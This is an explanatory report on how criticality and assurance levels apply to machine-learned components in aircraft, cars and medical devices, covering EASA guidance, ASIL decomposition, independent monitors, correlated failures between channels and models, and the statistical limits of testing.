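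More time does not help if the system leaves out an option. An airliner with a sick passenger might have twelve airports within range, and an assistant might show the pilots only the three it ranks highest. EASA accepts that a system which presents only some of the options is still at level 1B. The pilots can take their time comparing the three airports, but they can't tell from the screen whether the best one is among the other nine. To find out, they would have to do the search that the assistant was supposed to save them.

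Advice is still safer than action in many cases. A pilot may know something that the system does not, such as a closed runway, and a bad suggestion does no harm until someone follows it. But this protection depends on someone checking the advice, which may not happen. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA applies this reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. It proposes that a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. EASA also suggests in the paper that regulators ask whether people can realistically play the role a manufacturer expects of them, in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. For the collision warning, the manufacturer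 would have to explain what the pilots could verify in 20 seconds.

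## How a component's level is derived from its system's

Engineers set a level for a whole function, such as stopping a car or guiding a landing, then pass it down to the parts that carry out the function. By default, each part takes the highest level of any function it serves. Engineers can lower a part's level if a barrier stops it from disturbing anything dangerous, or if another part would prevent the harm when the first one fails. Most proposals for using AI in critical systems rely on another part to prevent the harm.

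### Inheritance and segregation

The default exists because an error in a minor routine can overwrite the memory of a major one or use up processor time that the major one needs. If the insulin pump's service-hour counter runs in the same program as the dosing model, a bug in the counter could corrupt the insulin rate, so the counter is class C along with the model.

Under the medical standard, IEC 62304, each software item inherits the class of the system it belongs to unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a different one and explains how it has segregated the items. The standard's example is running them on different processors that share no resources. Other methods are acceptable if the software's architecture makes them effective, for instance an operating system that gives each program its own memory and a fixed share of processor time.

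The only independence segregation requires is that the counter cannot disturb the dosing. The counter does not have to work as a backup, and it doesn't matter if both fail on the same day. Running the counter on a separate processor is not enough if the dosing program uses the count to decide when to recalibrate a sensor, because a wrong count could then change the dose.

Segregation can therefore lower the class only of parts that are harmless by themselves. The dosing model is class C on any processor because its ordinary output can kill. To lower its class, the manufacturer needs an external safeguard.

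Cars have a similar rule. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has a part, which ISO has marked for revision, on how elements with different automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) may coexist. The manufacturer must develop both elements to the higher level unless it shows that the lower-rated one cannot interfere with the higher-rated one. A camera network that supplies both a parking display and the emergency brakes takes the level of the brakes.

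### Splitting a requirement in cars

ASIL decomposition splits one safety requirement into two redundant ones with lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. If QM counts as 0 and A through D count as 1 through 4, each permitted pair adds up to the original level. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011) gives savings in cost and time as the motive.

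Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in B(D), because part of it still applies. For example, according to *Article #56* on FS Micro's functional safety blog, a chip rated QM(D) has no safety requirements for systematic faults but must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures.

The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must satisfy the original requirement by itself. Automotive SPIN adds that both must bring the car to the same safe state. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both inherit the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

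Suppose a car maker sells its emergency braking mainly to motorway commuters and therefore rates needless braking ASIL D. The car brakes only if a camera channel and a radar channel both report an obstacle. Either channel can prevent needless braking by correctly reporting an empty road, so the maker wants to rate each one ASIL B(D).

In a simplified version of BMW's eyes-off system described by Werling and colleagues, camera, radar and lidar channels each have their own neural network, and the car brakes if at least two of the three request it. An error in one channel cannot change the result, but no channel is reliable enough to satisfy the requirement by itself. The camera channel, for example, sometimes mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. All three channels therefore have to keep the original ASIL B. Werling and colleagues call this a limitation of the standard and suggest that a revised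 edition could allow a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits combine.

Requiring two channels to agree also increases the number of missed obstacles. If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000, and they miss different ones, the commuter car fails to brake for two in 1,000. Using three channels and braking when any two agree avoids this, because no single channel can trigger the brakes or block them.

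### Aviation's two options

In aviation, engineers begin with a functional failure set, which is the group of functions or items whose errors could together cause a given failure condition. Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, set out the options for independent members of such a set while the guidance was still in draft:

| Failure condition | Single member, or no independence | Option 1 | Option 2 |
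|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A for one member, at least C for the others | B for two members, at least C for any others |
| Hazardous | B | B for one member, at least D for the others | C for two members, at least D for any others |
| Major | C | C for one member | D for two members |

Any other member takes the level that its own errors would warrant or the minimum in the table, whichever is higher. The current edition, ARP4754B, appeared in December 2023. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* reports that the core principles are unchanged, but Afuzion's *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B* lists changes to level assignment among the updates, so some details may differ.

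Suppose a manufacturer wants an autopilot to land using both radio guidance and the runway detector. Under Option 1, the radio channel could have level A and the detector level C if the radio channel reliably prevents a detector error from causing worse than major harm. Option 2 would assign level B to both, which EASA does not currently accept for learned items.

The guidance distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the members have different functions and requirements, so a mistaken requirement does not affect both. Design independence means that they have different designs, which protects against errors in the code, the programming language or the design tools. Separate wiring and locations do not affect the level. Two runway networks on separate computers would have little functional independence, because they perform the same function to the same requirement.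 If the developers trained both on the same images, a gap in those images could also cause the same error in both.

Engineers cannot apply the options repeatedly. If A could become B plus B, and each B could become C plus C, four level C items might end up performing a level A function. Beland calls this repeated substitution "DALgebra". The guidance prevents it by requiring engineers to stay in the same row of the table however often they divide the function. The function as a whole and the integration of its parts also remain at level A, so building a level A function from two level B items is not easy.

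Under the draft, likelihood can affect the level only when a system protects against an outside event, such as fire or windshear. The level can then depend partly on how probable that event is. This exception does not cover operations that pilots plan, and Beland names automatic landing as an example, so it could not lower the runway detector's level.

### A simple monitor over a learned component

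Engineers most often propose an unequal split for AI. They develop the learned component at a low level and add a simple monitor, developed at a high level, that can override it. In a car this split is D plus QM, and in an aircraft it is a form of Option 1.

A simple monitor can reach a high level at reasonable cost. Beland notes that engineers may treat relays, simple logic devices and similar items as equivalent to level A if they have fully tested or analysed those items. If the safety argument relies only on the monitor, developers can retrain the network without repeating the most demanding work.

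Suppose a driverless shuttle must never exceed 20 km/h on a hospital campus. A neural network drives it, and a monitor reads the wheel sensors and cuts the motor if the speed goes above 20 km/h. The monitor needs no data about the road, because the wheel sensors show the excess speed whatever made the network speed up. The steering limiter that allows lane-keeping software to be QM works the same way.

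Other dangers are harder to quantify. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Their monitor has an environment guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, as well as recovery actions. On the shuttle, the guards could check whether the weather is within the approved limits, whether the sensors are working, and whether the commands are acceptable. A low level for the network is justified only if the guards together detect every dangerous error it can make, in time for the recovery action to work.

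A simple monitor cannot catch a network's failure to detect a pedestrian, because the network's output is the same as it would be for an empty road. The speed and steering are within their limits, and the sensors are working. To recognise the error, the monitor has to detect the pedestrian itself. That requires its own perception system, which will almost certainly be a learned component too, and that component then needs the high level.

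A monitor also has little time to react. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software keeps track of the vehicle through brief gaps in detection but drops it after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector processes ten images per second, a monitor that reacts when the track is dropped has half a second to prevent the crash.

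A monitor could look for conditions in which the network is likely to fail, instead of looking for the pedestrian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains why this is difficult, using the example of a traffic sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was built for. A rare European sign is within them, but the training images may contain too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a particular sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A check for unfamiliar images is least likely to catch this last failure, since the sign resembles images in the training set.

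According to EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, monitoring the limits can be relatively simple when the input consists of a few categories or a table of values, but much more complicated for images and language. For example, a monitor can easily check that the temperature is above freezing, but it has no similar threshold for whether the network can handle a particular street scene.

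A second perception system can catch some of these errors. In a test in *The Safety Shell* (2023), one channel places a pedestrian at a safe distance from the road, while another places them dangerously close. The system checks the first channel's planned path against the second channel's perception of the scene and predicts a collision. This works because the second channel perceives the scene separately, but such a channel is far more complex than a speed limiter.

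Werling and colleagues describe a compromise that frees the driving software, but not the perception, from the high criticality level. One channel plans a comfortable drive and is not safety-critical, because three braking channels intervene if it does not respond sufficiently. The braking channels only have to detect an object in the lane and keep a safe distance from it, but they still depend on neural networks, each of which needs the full ASIL B.

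### Two channels with shared failures

Suppose the shuttle has two channels that look for pedestrians, each of which misses one in 1,000. It brakes if either channel detects someone, so it hits a pedestrian only if both miss. If the failures are independent, the probability is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures are shared, perhaps because both struggle with people in dark clothing at night. The shared failures happen once in 10,000 encounters, and the other 90% are independent:

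(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001008

The pair now fails about once in 9,900 encounters, a hundred times as often as before. The second channel makes the shuttle ten times safer than one channel alone, instead of a thousand times. Shared failures account for more than 99% of the total, so reducing the channels' independent failures would barely lower the failure rate. With 10% of failures shared, even a second channel that never failed independently could improve safety only tenfold.

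The pair's failure rate is hard to estimate from the individual rates alone. The pair could miss anywhere from no pedestrians, if the channels never failed together, to one in 1,000, if they shared every failure and the second channel added nothing.

Using different kinds of sensors reduces the overlap in their failures but does not remove it. Bright sun can blind a camera while radar still measures distance. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software faults such as frozen images can corrupt the data before the system combines it. It also warns that a disturbance outside the car can interact with worn equipment to produce errors that resemble ordinary clutter. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object because their software has difficulty separating it from the background.

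Shared failures are also hard to measure because they are rare. In an illustrative calculation, Werling and colleagues test three sensors on 1,000 pedestrian encounters and find zero, one and two misses. With two-out-of-three voting and independent sensors, they estimate a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so assuming independence reduces the data needed a hundredfold.

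If one encounter in 10,000 caused two sensors to fail at once, the true probability would be about ten times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters would include no such failure nine times out of ten, and developers would need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore allows developers to split a target between channels only after analysing whether the channels are independent, and requires them to include any dependence in the statistical model.

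*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) attempts such an analysis for driverless freight trains. The two channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, and a statistical test checks whether their networks miss obstacles independently. Fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras, so the analysis assumes that at least one channel will detect the bad weather and report a fault. This approach gives a regulator concrete evidence to examine, but the result depends on that assumption and on having enough test data to reveal rare cases where both networks miss the same obstacle.

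### Programs and models that fail together

In the 1980s many engineers hoped to get software versions that failed independently by asking separate teams to write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defence problem, all from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

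Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and in two of those cases eight versions failed at once. They rejected the hypothesis of independence with very high confidence. Some inputs were harder than others, so different programmers made mistakes in handling the same ones.

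The experiment shows that engineers cannot assume versions will fail independently just because people wrote them separately. It doesn't show that separate versions are useless, since most failures in one version did not occur in most of the others. The experiment used students and one small problem, so engineers cannot apply its figures to other software. Beland says that the aviation options are not meant to endorse this kind of multiversion programming.

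Separately trained AI models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

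This affects designs in which one model monitors another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds that none of them could solve some open-ended maths and coding problems, which limits the accuracy of any voting scheme. Correlations between pairs of models understate how often all the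 models fail on the same problem by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined whether choosing models from different families solves the problem. They asked 15 models to judge true and false claims, and also trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. For two channels with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both accept a false claim is

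p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one type of classifier, pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing families is largely illusory. That holds for models that often make mistakes, because many of their errors coincide by chance. For the shuttle's channels, with error rates of one in 1,000, nearly all joint failures would come from the correlation. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove more than a quarter of these failures, but the two channels would still fail together about 260 times as often as an independent pair.

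These results come from language models answering questions, so they cannot be used to estimate a correlation for a camera and a radar, which receive different information. They are more relevant as a warning about two networks that process the same camera image, or about a language model that checks another model's text.

### EASA's rule for items inside an AI constituent

In Issue 02 of its guidance, EASA does not allow manufacturers to reduce the assurance level of items within an AI constituent. A constituent is a group of hardware and software items that includes at least one learned model. For the runway detector, the constituent could include the network, the code that prepares the image for it, and the code that converts its output into a position.

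The runway outline for night landings, for example, is a level C function. Under Option 2, two independent networks could each have level D, and their software would have to meet 36 fewer objectives. EASA's rule prevents this if both networks are in the same constituent. Different constituents in one system may still have different levels if the safety analysis supports it.

EASA justifies the rule by citing limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting some of EASA's more demanding objectives, and it plans to revisit the rule as experience grows. The evidence on shared errors also supports the rule, because items in one constituent often use the same sensor, training data or tools, and manufacturers rarely have enough data to measure how often the items fail together. The rule also stops a manufacturer from reducing its work by dividing a network into pieces and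 calling them redundant.

The main objection is that good evidence of independence makes no difference under the rule. A manufacturer might use different sensors, train the networks on separate data and test for shared failures, as in the freight train study, but still get no reduction in level within the constituent. Manufacturers therefore have less reason to add a second channel, even though it could make the aircraft safer. The result can also depend on where the manufacturer draws the boundary, because two networks might count as one constituent or as two.

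EASA partly addresses the boundary problem by asking manufacturers to take particular care with duplicated functions, for example by checking that errors in supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. This check matters more than the boundary, but it needs a lot of data when failures are rare. Until manufacturers can supply that data, the rule is easier to defend for two networks that share a camera than for channels with different sensors.

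## What a level can demand of a learned component

A higher criticality level makes a part more expensive to develop, which is worthwhile only if the extra work prevents dangerous errors. There is little evidence of how many errors this work prevents, even for conventional software. Learned components raise a further problem, because some of the extra work does not examine what they have learned.

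### Evidence from conventional software

Reviews and tests find errors, but it is uncertain how many additional dangerous errors developers remove when they work to a higher level. In its 2007 review, the National Research Council found too little data on software failures to judge which methods work, and called for better evidence. Airborne software has a very good safety record, but the safety culture of the companies that write it could explain this as much as the guidelines they follow.

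The most direct comparison of levels comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Analysts working for the British government used static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it, to re-examine software that had already gone through aviation's software process. German and Mooney (2001) reported in *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis* that the analysts still found errors, and that level A code was not discernibly better than level B code.

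The comparison between levels A and B is weaker evidence against levels than it first appears. These levels differ by only two objectives and some independent checking, so the comparison doesn't cover the much larger step from D to C. Also, many errors in code never cause a failure.

Another small study supports the opposite view. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, first tested a satellite's attitude control program against its requirements. They then added tests until they reached MC/DC, the coverage that aviation requires only at level A. The added tests found important errors the first set had missed.

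One aircraft and one satellite can't establish a trend, and a better study would be hard to run. The teams that write level A software may be more experienced and may keep their programs simpler, so a lower error rate would not prove that the objectives caused it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to get several teams to build the same product at each level, then run every version long enough to see rare failures.

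Learned components are easier to study in one way: they make mistakes often enough to count. A company could train one runway detector under strict data rules and another under loose ones, then compare their errors on the same images. Regulators could use such experiments to decide which rules to require at each level, although the results would hold only for the kinds of images tested.

### Tracing and coverage in a neural network

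DO-178C requires developers to trace source code to requirements and, from level C upwards, to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Neither task reveals much about learned behaviour, as a small neural network for collision avoidance shows.

ACAS X is the planned successor to the system that warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft. It takes its advice from tables that fill hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) work with two simplified, open-source versions. The horizontal version advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. It consists of 40 networks, each with three layers of 100 nodes and about 21,000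 learned numbers.

The program that runs such a network mostly multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, and developers can trace it to a requirement to perform those operations. But the same program runs whether the advice is to turn left or right. The advice depends on the network's 21,000 numbers, and developers generally cannot trace any one of them to a requirement such as turning away from an aircraft on the right.

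Coverage has the same weakness. A single input can run every statement in the program. The main decision is whether a node's result is negative, and one run through 300 nodes will usually include both outcomes. One test can therefore achieve nearly all the coverage that even level A requires. A network with random numbers in place of the learned ones would achieve coverage just as easily.

Other demands still make sense for a learned component, and some become easier to meet. Developers still have to control versions and show that the program is fast enough. The horizontal networks, together with a table that corrects their mistakes, take about 20 millionths of a second per answer on a workstation processor, and ACAS X needs one answer per second. A network also does the same calculations for every input, so its running time is more predictable than that of a program with many branches.

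### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the lost demands with learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the resulting model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. EASA's reason is that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process.

The work starts with a description of how people will use the system and under what conditions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) treat this description as central in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. For the runway detector, the conditions might include runway type, weather, time of day and the distance from which the camera must find the runway. This description, which EASA calls the operational design domain, partly replaces tracing. Developers can't link an output to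 a line of code that implements a requirement, but they can check whether the input was within the conditions they prepared for.

The developers then write requirements for the data. The images must be correctly labelled and represent the whole domain, including rare conditions. An average can hide a gap in the data. If night landings in snow make up 0.5% of the test images and the detector misses 20% of those runways, those misses add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall miss rate.

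After training, developers verify the model against its requirements. They verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs, for example by rounding its weights. Conventional development is drawn as a V, running from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA draws the process for learned components as a W, with one V for data and training and a second for implementation.

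Developers must show robustness and generalisation, among other properties. Robustness means that the model keeps giving acceptable answers when its input changes slightly, for instance through camera noise. Generalisation means that it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. EASA's 2024 guidance, Issue 02, requires a numerical limit on the difference in performance.

One way to get such a limit is from statistical learning theory. Suppose a network takes b bits to store and its developers train it on n independent examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is higher than its training error rate by at most

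√((0.69b + 3) ÷ 2n)

A network the size of those used for horizontal collision avoidance takes up about 675,000 bits. With a million training examples, the formula gives a limit of 48 percentage points. For an image network with 25 million learned parameters, it gives a meaningless limit of more than 1,600 percentage points.

Testing the finished model on separate data gives a much better limit, because the model can no longer adapt to the examples and the term with b disappears. With 10,000 independent test images, the model's true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. EASA's 2026 draft, Proposed Issue 03, would divide the objective into a limit set beforehand and one established afterwards. Christensen and colleagues expect the limit set beforehand to remain out of reach for large networks.

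Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, also funded a two-year project that EASA managed on how developers could meet these objectives. *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the results, describes the work of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They studied methods for checking whether data are complete and representative, and whether models generalise and are robust.

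### How far testing can go

A margin of 1.2 percentage points is good enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one, but far too coarse for the failure rates that aviation associates with serious accidents. Engineers need about 3/r hours of testing without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below r per hour. The table applies this rule to aviation's severity classes, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day.

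| Class of failure condition | Rate per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 8,200 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 82 years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 months |
| Minor | 10⁻³ (for reference) | 3,000 | 3 days |

A manufacturer could just about demonstrate the rate for a major failure this way, but not the rate for a hazardous one. One failure during the test raises the required hours from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or roughly 470,000 hours for a major failure condition. The higher figure assumes that the developers do not change the model, since retraining it to correct the error would restart the test.

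The test hours also have to resemble real service. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, but they may all show the same few runways in the same weather. Recorded flights and simulators are cheaper than test flights. Simulated hours help only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause errors, and engineers may not know what those conditions are.

### From an aircraft's safety objective to a model's error rate

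Even when the target is modest, someone has to work out what it requires of the model. An aircraft's target is a rate of dangerous events per flight hour, but developers measure a vision model by the share of images it gets wrong. Pai sets out a method for converting one into the other, using the system that warns taxiing pilots about No Entry signs.

The loss of the warning is a minor failure condition, so the starting point is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Over an average flight of four hours, that allows 4 × 10⁻³. An analysis of everything that could cause the loss gives a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the learned component misses. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so the budget for each sign is half as much:

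4 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

The component may therefore miss one sign in 5,000. The neural network needs a separate requirement for individual images, because it sees each sign in a sequence of 12. Ordinary software counts the detections and confirms the sign if there are enough, in any order. Pai's method derives the number of detections needed and the share of images in which the network may miss the sign.

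To see how the two are related, suppose that the software needs six detections out of 12. It then misses a sign if the network fails on seven or more images. If the network fails on each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p at 12%, the result is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the budget. If the software needed only three detections, the network could fail on 29% of images. But three false detections would then be enough to warn the pilots about a sign that isn't there.

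This would make testing far easier. To demonstrate the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly, the developers would have to test about 15,000 signs without a miss. To show that p is below 12%, they could test 1,000 images of different signs and accept up to 100 failures.

The saving depends on the network failing independently on each image, but images of the same sign share conditions such as weather. Suppose the network fails on 5% of images in clear weather and 30% in fog, and that an airport has fog 20% of the time. The average failure rate is 10%, which meets the requirement. But in fog the component misses about one sign in 26, so over the year it misses about one in 130, almost 40 times the budget. The developers therefore need a requirement for fog as well as one for the average image, or the airline has to stop relying on the system in fog.

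Pai defines a model's failure probability by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. The figure therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings. At an airport with fog only 2% of the time, the same network would fail on 5.5% of images. The method assumes that the camera works, is correctly calibrated and stays firmly in place, and that the model does not keep learning in service. Other parts of the safety assessment must cover a loose or dirty camera.

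### A network checked on every input

Developers can avoid statistics if they can check every input, and Christensen and colleagues do this for their simplified collision avoidance systems. The horizontal version has about 2.2 million possible combinations of rounded inputs, and the vertical version, which advises pilots to climb or descend, has about 36 million. For each combination, they compare the network's advice with the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system gives the stored answer if there is one and runs the network otherwise. They call the network and stored answers together a safety net.

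The horizontal networks were right for an average of 99.65% of combinations and the vertical ones for 97.77%. With the stored corrections, both systems match their tables for every combination. The horizontal system takes up less than 5 megabytes and the vertical one about 223, so either would fit on a current flight computer. A worse network would only need more stored corrections. The developers train and test the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake but is acceptable here because the data includes every possible combination.

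This is a much stronger result than any test on a sample, but it covers only the rounded values. Real distances and angles fall between them, and the system uses the nearest combination, so the guarantee does not cover whether its advice is the best for the exact position. The full ACAS X standards also cover far more situations. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion combinations for each part of the horizontal system, compared with 53,792 in theirs. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, so any unsafe advice in the table would remain in the system.

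The method works because the table contains the right answer for every combination. Nobody has such a table for runway images. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale images, and most show nothing recognisable.

Mathematical proof can establish some properties that sampling cannot, without checking every input. An early tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of collision avoidance networks, but its running time grows exponentially with network size. Newer tools work on larger networks, though a comparison cited by Christensen and colleagues found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

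### How AI guidance outside aviation uses levels

Other guidance on AI also asks for evidence about data and performance, but does not agree on what a criticality level should change.

| Document | Publisher | Approach | Role of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | ISO | Adds AI development steps to the existing car standards | Keeps the ASIL and adds no scale of its own |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | ISO and IEC | Classifies the AI technology and how a system uses it | Adds two classifications alongside the SIL |
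| SCSC-153B (2022) | Safety-Critical Systems Club, Britain | Lists objectives for the computation, the system architecture and the whole platform | Organises the work by objective, not by grade |
| AMLAS (2021) | University of York | Builds a safety argument in six stages | Has no levels; the evidence should suit the risk |

ISO/PAS 8800 covers data collection, training, testing and monitoring in use. A manufacturer still derives an ASIL for the emergency braking, but the document doesn't convert ASIL B or D into a number of training images or an acceptable miss rate. The manufacturer has to derive those figures from the car's safety requirements and justify them.

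TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The first classification is based on whether existing safety standards can handle the technology. They can for Class I. Class II requires additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The second classification, usage level, describes how directly the AI affects safety. A learned model that decides when to shut the valve on a pressure tank is at level A1. A model that only runs the tank's ordinary control system is at level C, because its errors can make the safety function act more often. A model that can't affect the safety function at all is at level D.

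TR 5469 separates how much depends on the component from whether anyone knows how to assure it, while a SIL combines the two. Extra reviews will not solve the problem of a Class III network at level A1. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-related systems. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

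Under AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developers start with the safety requirements that the larger system places on the learned component, then justify the model's requirements, data, training, verification and deployment in turn. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the developers must keep the verification data separate from the data used to build the model. An argument for a dosing model and one for a parking display would have the same structure, and the assessor has to decide whether the evidence in each is strong enough for the risk.

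Lists of graded tasks are easier to check than arguments, and two assessors are more likely to reach the same verdict. But there is little evidence that each extra task makes conventional software safer, and the tasks for learned components are newer still. To make an argument, developers have to explain why a test or a data rule reduces a particular danger. The National Research Council favoured this approach for software in general, with explicit claims and supporting evidence. But a persuasive writer can make poor evidence look adequate, so assessors need to understand both the system and machine learning.

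### EASA's ceiling

EASA combines graded objectives with a limit on how high the levels may go. Under Issue 02, it does not expect to accept items at IDAL A or B in supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers. The highest available level is therefore C. For unsupervised learning, where a model looks for patterns in data without such answers, the highest is D. A stricter limit can make sense even if these models are no worse, because developers have less to check them against.

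The ceiling allows the runway detector, which uses supervised learning, to provide the outline for night landings at level C but not to steer the autopilot by itself at level A. This fits the limits of testing, since a fleet can accumulate 300,000 hours in less than a year but not 30 million. It also fits experience so far. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown some learned systems, including a runway sign classifier, to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, but regard the standard methods as insufficient above that level.

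A fixed ceiling applies equally to learned components that differ greatly. A collision avoidance system with a safety net matches its specification on every rounded input, while a vision model may have an unknown weakness in fog. Christensen and colleagues argue that their method meets several of EASA's most difficult objectives by design. Meeting them does not raise the ceiling, however, and a collision avoidance system needs level A because wrong advice from it could be catastrophic. EASA could reasonably make an exception for small models with complete specifications, but the method would first have to work on a full-size system.

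The rules that may replace Issue 02 are unfinished. EASA expects the draft in NPA 2025-07 to maintain the current level of safety. The draft applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace reports that later extensions will cover other techniques, including generative AI. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. According to ELISA, ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for learned components in aircraft, was due by the end of the year.

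### Credit for a net safety benefit

Proposed Issue 03 would reportedly let an EASA board lower a system's level by one step for a net safety benefit, except where a failure could be catastrophic. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the level also could not fall below a set minimum, but the post covers only the draft's opening chapters and does not give the minimum. EASA does not mention the reduction in its announcement of the draft and still lists the document as proposed on its consultation page.

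The idea addresses a gap in the usual method. Suppose a learned warning system for small aircraft would prevent ten fatal accidents a year and cause one. An ordinary safety assessment sets the level from the one accident it would cause and gives no credit for the ten it would prevent. If the work for that level is so expensive that nobody builds the system, there will be nine more fatal accidents a year than there would have been with it.

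A hazardous failure condition normally calls for level B, which Issue 02 does not allow for learned items. If EASA applied the one-level reduction before checking the item against that limit, the item would be at level C and the manufacturer could seek approval. A reduction from C to D would remove 36 software objectives.

The manufacturer has to show that the system prevents more accidents than it causes, which is difficult because both kinds are rare. The manufacturer would also do less assurance work on the system, even though the reduction is justified by the system's low error rate. EASA has said that AI cannot lower safety expectations, so the board would need strong evidence of the benefit from another source.

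Some of it could come from shadow operations, which the draft would also allow. The system runs on real flights without affecting them, and engineers compare its output with what happened. They would soon find errors that occur once in 1,000 hours, but a fleet of 100 aircraft would need 82 years to demonstrate that the system meets the rate allowed for a hazardous failure. Shadow operations also can't show how pilots respond to the warnings, because the pilots don't see them.

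## Components classed too low

All the schemes depend on someone setting the level correctly. If engineers give a component a lower level than its real contribution to harm warrants, its developers can complete every required task and still skip the work that would have revealed the danger. Engineers usually set the level too low because of one of four errors.

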